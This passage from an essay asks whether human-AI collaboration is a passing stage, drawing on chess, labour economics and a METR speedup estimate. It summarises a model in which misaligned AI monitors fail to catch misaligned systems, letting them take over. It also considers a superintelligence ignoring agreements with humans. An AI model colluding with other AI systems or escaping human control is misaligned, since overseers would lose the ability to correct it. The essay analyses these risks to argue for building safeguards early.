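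The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a different reason for optimism in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, machines take over old tasks while people invent new and more complex ones, which humans at first do better than machines. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labour becomes cheaper, so businesses have more reason to create tasks for people. In the model, this can keep human work going indefinitely. David Autor and colleagues provide some historical support, estimating that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940.

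New tasks have appeared in 2026 too, as people direct groups of AI agents, decide what to delegate and check the results. Evans and colleagues think we are only entering the era of centaurs. They could be right, but that era may not last. Coaching several chess programs, as Cramton and Stephen did, was also a new human task, and their skill at it was valuable for perhaps ten years.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks protect workers only if people start out better at them than machines. A superintelligence would probably be better at nearly all of them from the start. Even in their model, machines can end up doing everything if they become cheap enough compared with labour. We can learn little about that case from past jobs, because no earlier machine could learn a new occupation as quickly as a person.

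A related argument is that people will still do the slowest part of the work. If AI instantly did half of the work on a project, the project would go twice as fast, and if it did 90 per cent, ten times as fast. However fast AI became, people would still need the same time for their part, which would limit the pace of the whole project. Human work could therefore become more valuable as AI took over the rest.

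METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits this picture fairly well. If AI caused all of that increase, it was saving about half the time the work used to take. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, the saving would be 23 and 67 per cent. People may have been what still limited the pace, but experiments also take time to run, and researchers may have to wait for computers.

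Where people are the slowest step, companies that compete on speed have a strong reason to replace them. Human work at that step will survive only if AI can't do it well enough, or if customers or the law require a human. The argument gives good reason to expect human work to last longer than AI's test scores suggest, but it doesn't show that the work will be permanent.

### Three different endings

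People who call symbiosis a passing stage may mean that joint work will end, that human influence will end or that the relationship itself will end. These needn't happen together.

Joint work ends when people no longer improve the result. This has nearly happened in chess, but people have kept all their influence over the game. They decide whether a tournament allows engines, hold a world championship for humans only, and could change the rules. The relationship has also continued, since nearly every serious player trains with an engine. Players use the engine as a tool, even though it is far better at the game than they are.

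Humans could also lose their influence while still working with AI. For example, people in a warehouse might pack the boxes because robots can't yet handle fragile goods, while an AI decides what they pack, how fast they work and whom to dismiss. The owners approve whatever it recommends. The packers might be essential to this joint work, but nobody would call them the AI's partners.

The relationship ends only if humans or AI no longer exist, or if they stop having anything to do with each other, as might happen if an AI left for another part of the solar system. More plausibly, the relationship would continue even after they stopped working together and humans lost their influence, with the AI acting as people's guardian.

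Evidence from chess supports the first claim, and evidence from research suggests something similar may happen there. Neither is much evidence about the second, because chess engines have no goal of controlling institutions. But the first ending could help to bring about the second. While AI needs people's work, they have influence because they can withhold it. Once AI no longer needs it, their influence would depend on law, property and what AI valued, and they might also have lost the skills to check its advice.

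### What a passing stage could still achieve

A temporary partnership can have lasting effects. Suppose an elderly couple intend to give their house to their son. While they still own it, they can make the gift conditional on a registered right to live there for life. If they give him the house first and ask for the right later, they will have to hope that he agrees.

Mohseni makes the same point about AI. Any arrangement that commits AI to future terms is itself a bargain, so people will get better terms if they make it while they still have leverage. He advises people to use that time to find ways to verify an AI's alignment, enforce its commitments and give it goals it can satisfy.

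The couple's right is worth having because a court can enforce it against their son. There might be no court that could enforce an agreement between humans and a superintelligence, so an early agreement could become worthless once AI was strong enough to ignore it. An agreement would be more likely to last if people used their leverage to change what kind of AI existed as well as to get promises from it. For example, they could refuse to deploy any system whose aims they couldn't check.

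Another of Mohseni's results suggests why such early choices could matter long after humans had lost their leverage. He considers a population in which aligned AI systems leave some resources for humans and misaligned ones keep everything. If AI systems also do the monitoring, misaligned ones become harder to catch as they spread, because more of the monitors are misaligned too. Suppose aligned systems leave humans a tenth of their resources, and honest monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned systems and take half of what each of those has. In the model, misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more than half. These numbers are only illustrative, but in a world like this, people could permanently influence the outcome by keeping misaligned systems rare at the start. Mohseni nevertheless recommends that the monitors come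 from outside the population they monitor.

People could also use the stage to settle matters among themselves. Workers could demand shares in AI companies while they can still strike, so that they have an income after their labour loses its value. Voters could write into law which decisions need human consent. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was willing to tell people how to control it. It would be safer for people to work out some of how to control it beforehand.

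How much of this is feasible depends on how long the stage lasts, and past estimates of that have been unreliable. In 1958, Ireland first proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty was ready for signature in 1968. If humans and AI work together on AI research for about as long as they did in chess, governments would have time to negotiate something comparable. If the stage lasts only two or three years, people will have to rely mostly on rules that a single government or company can adopt quickly.
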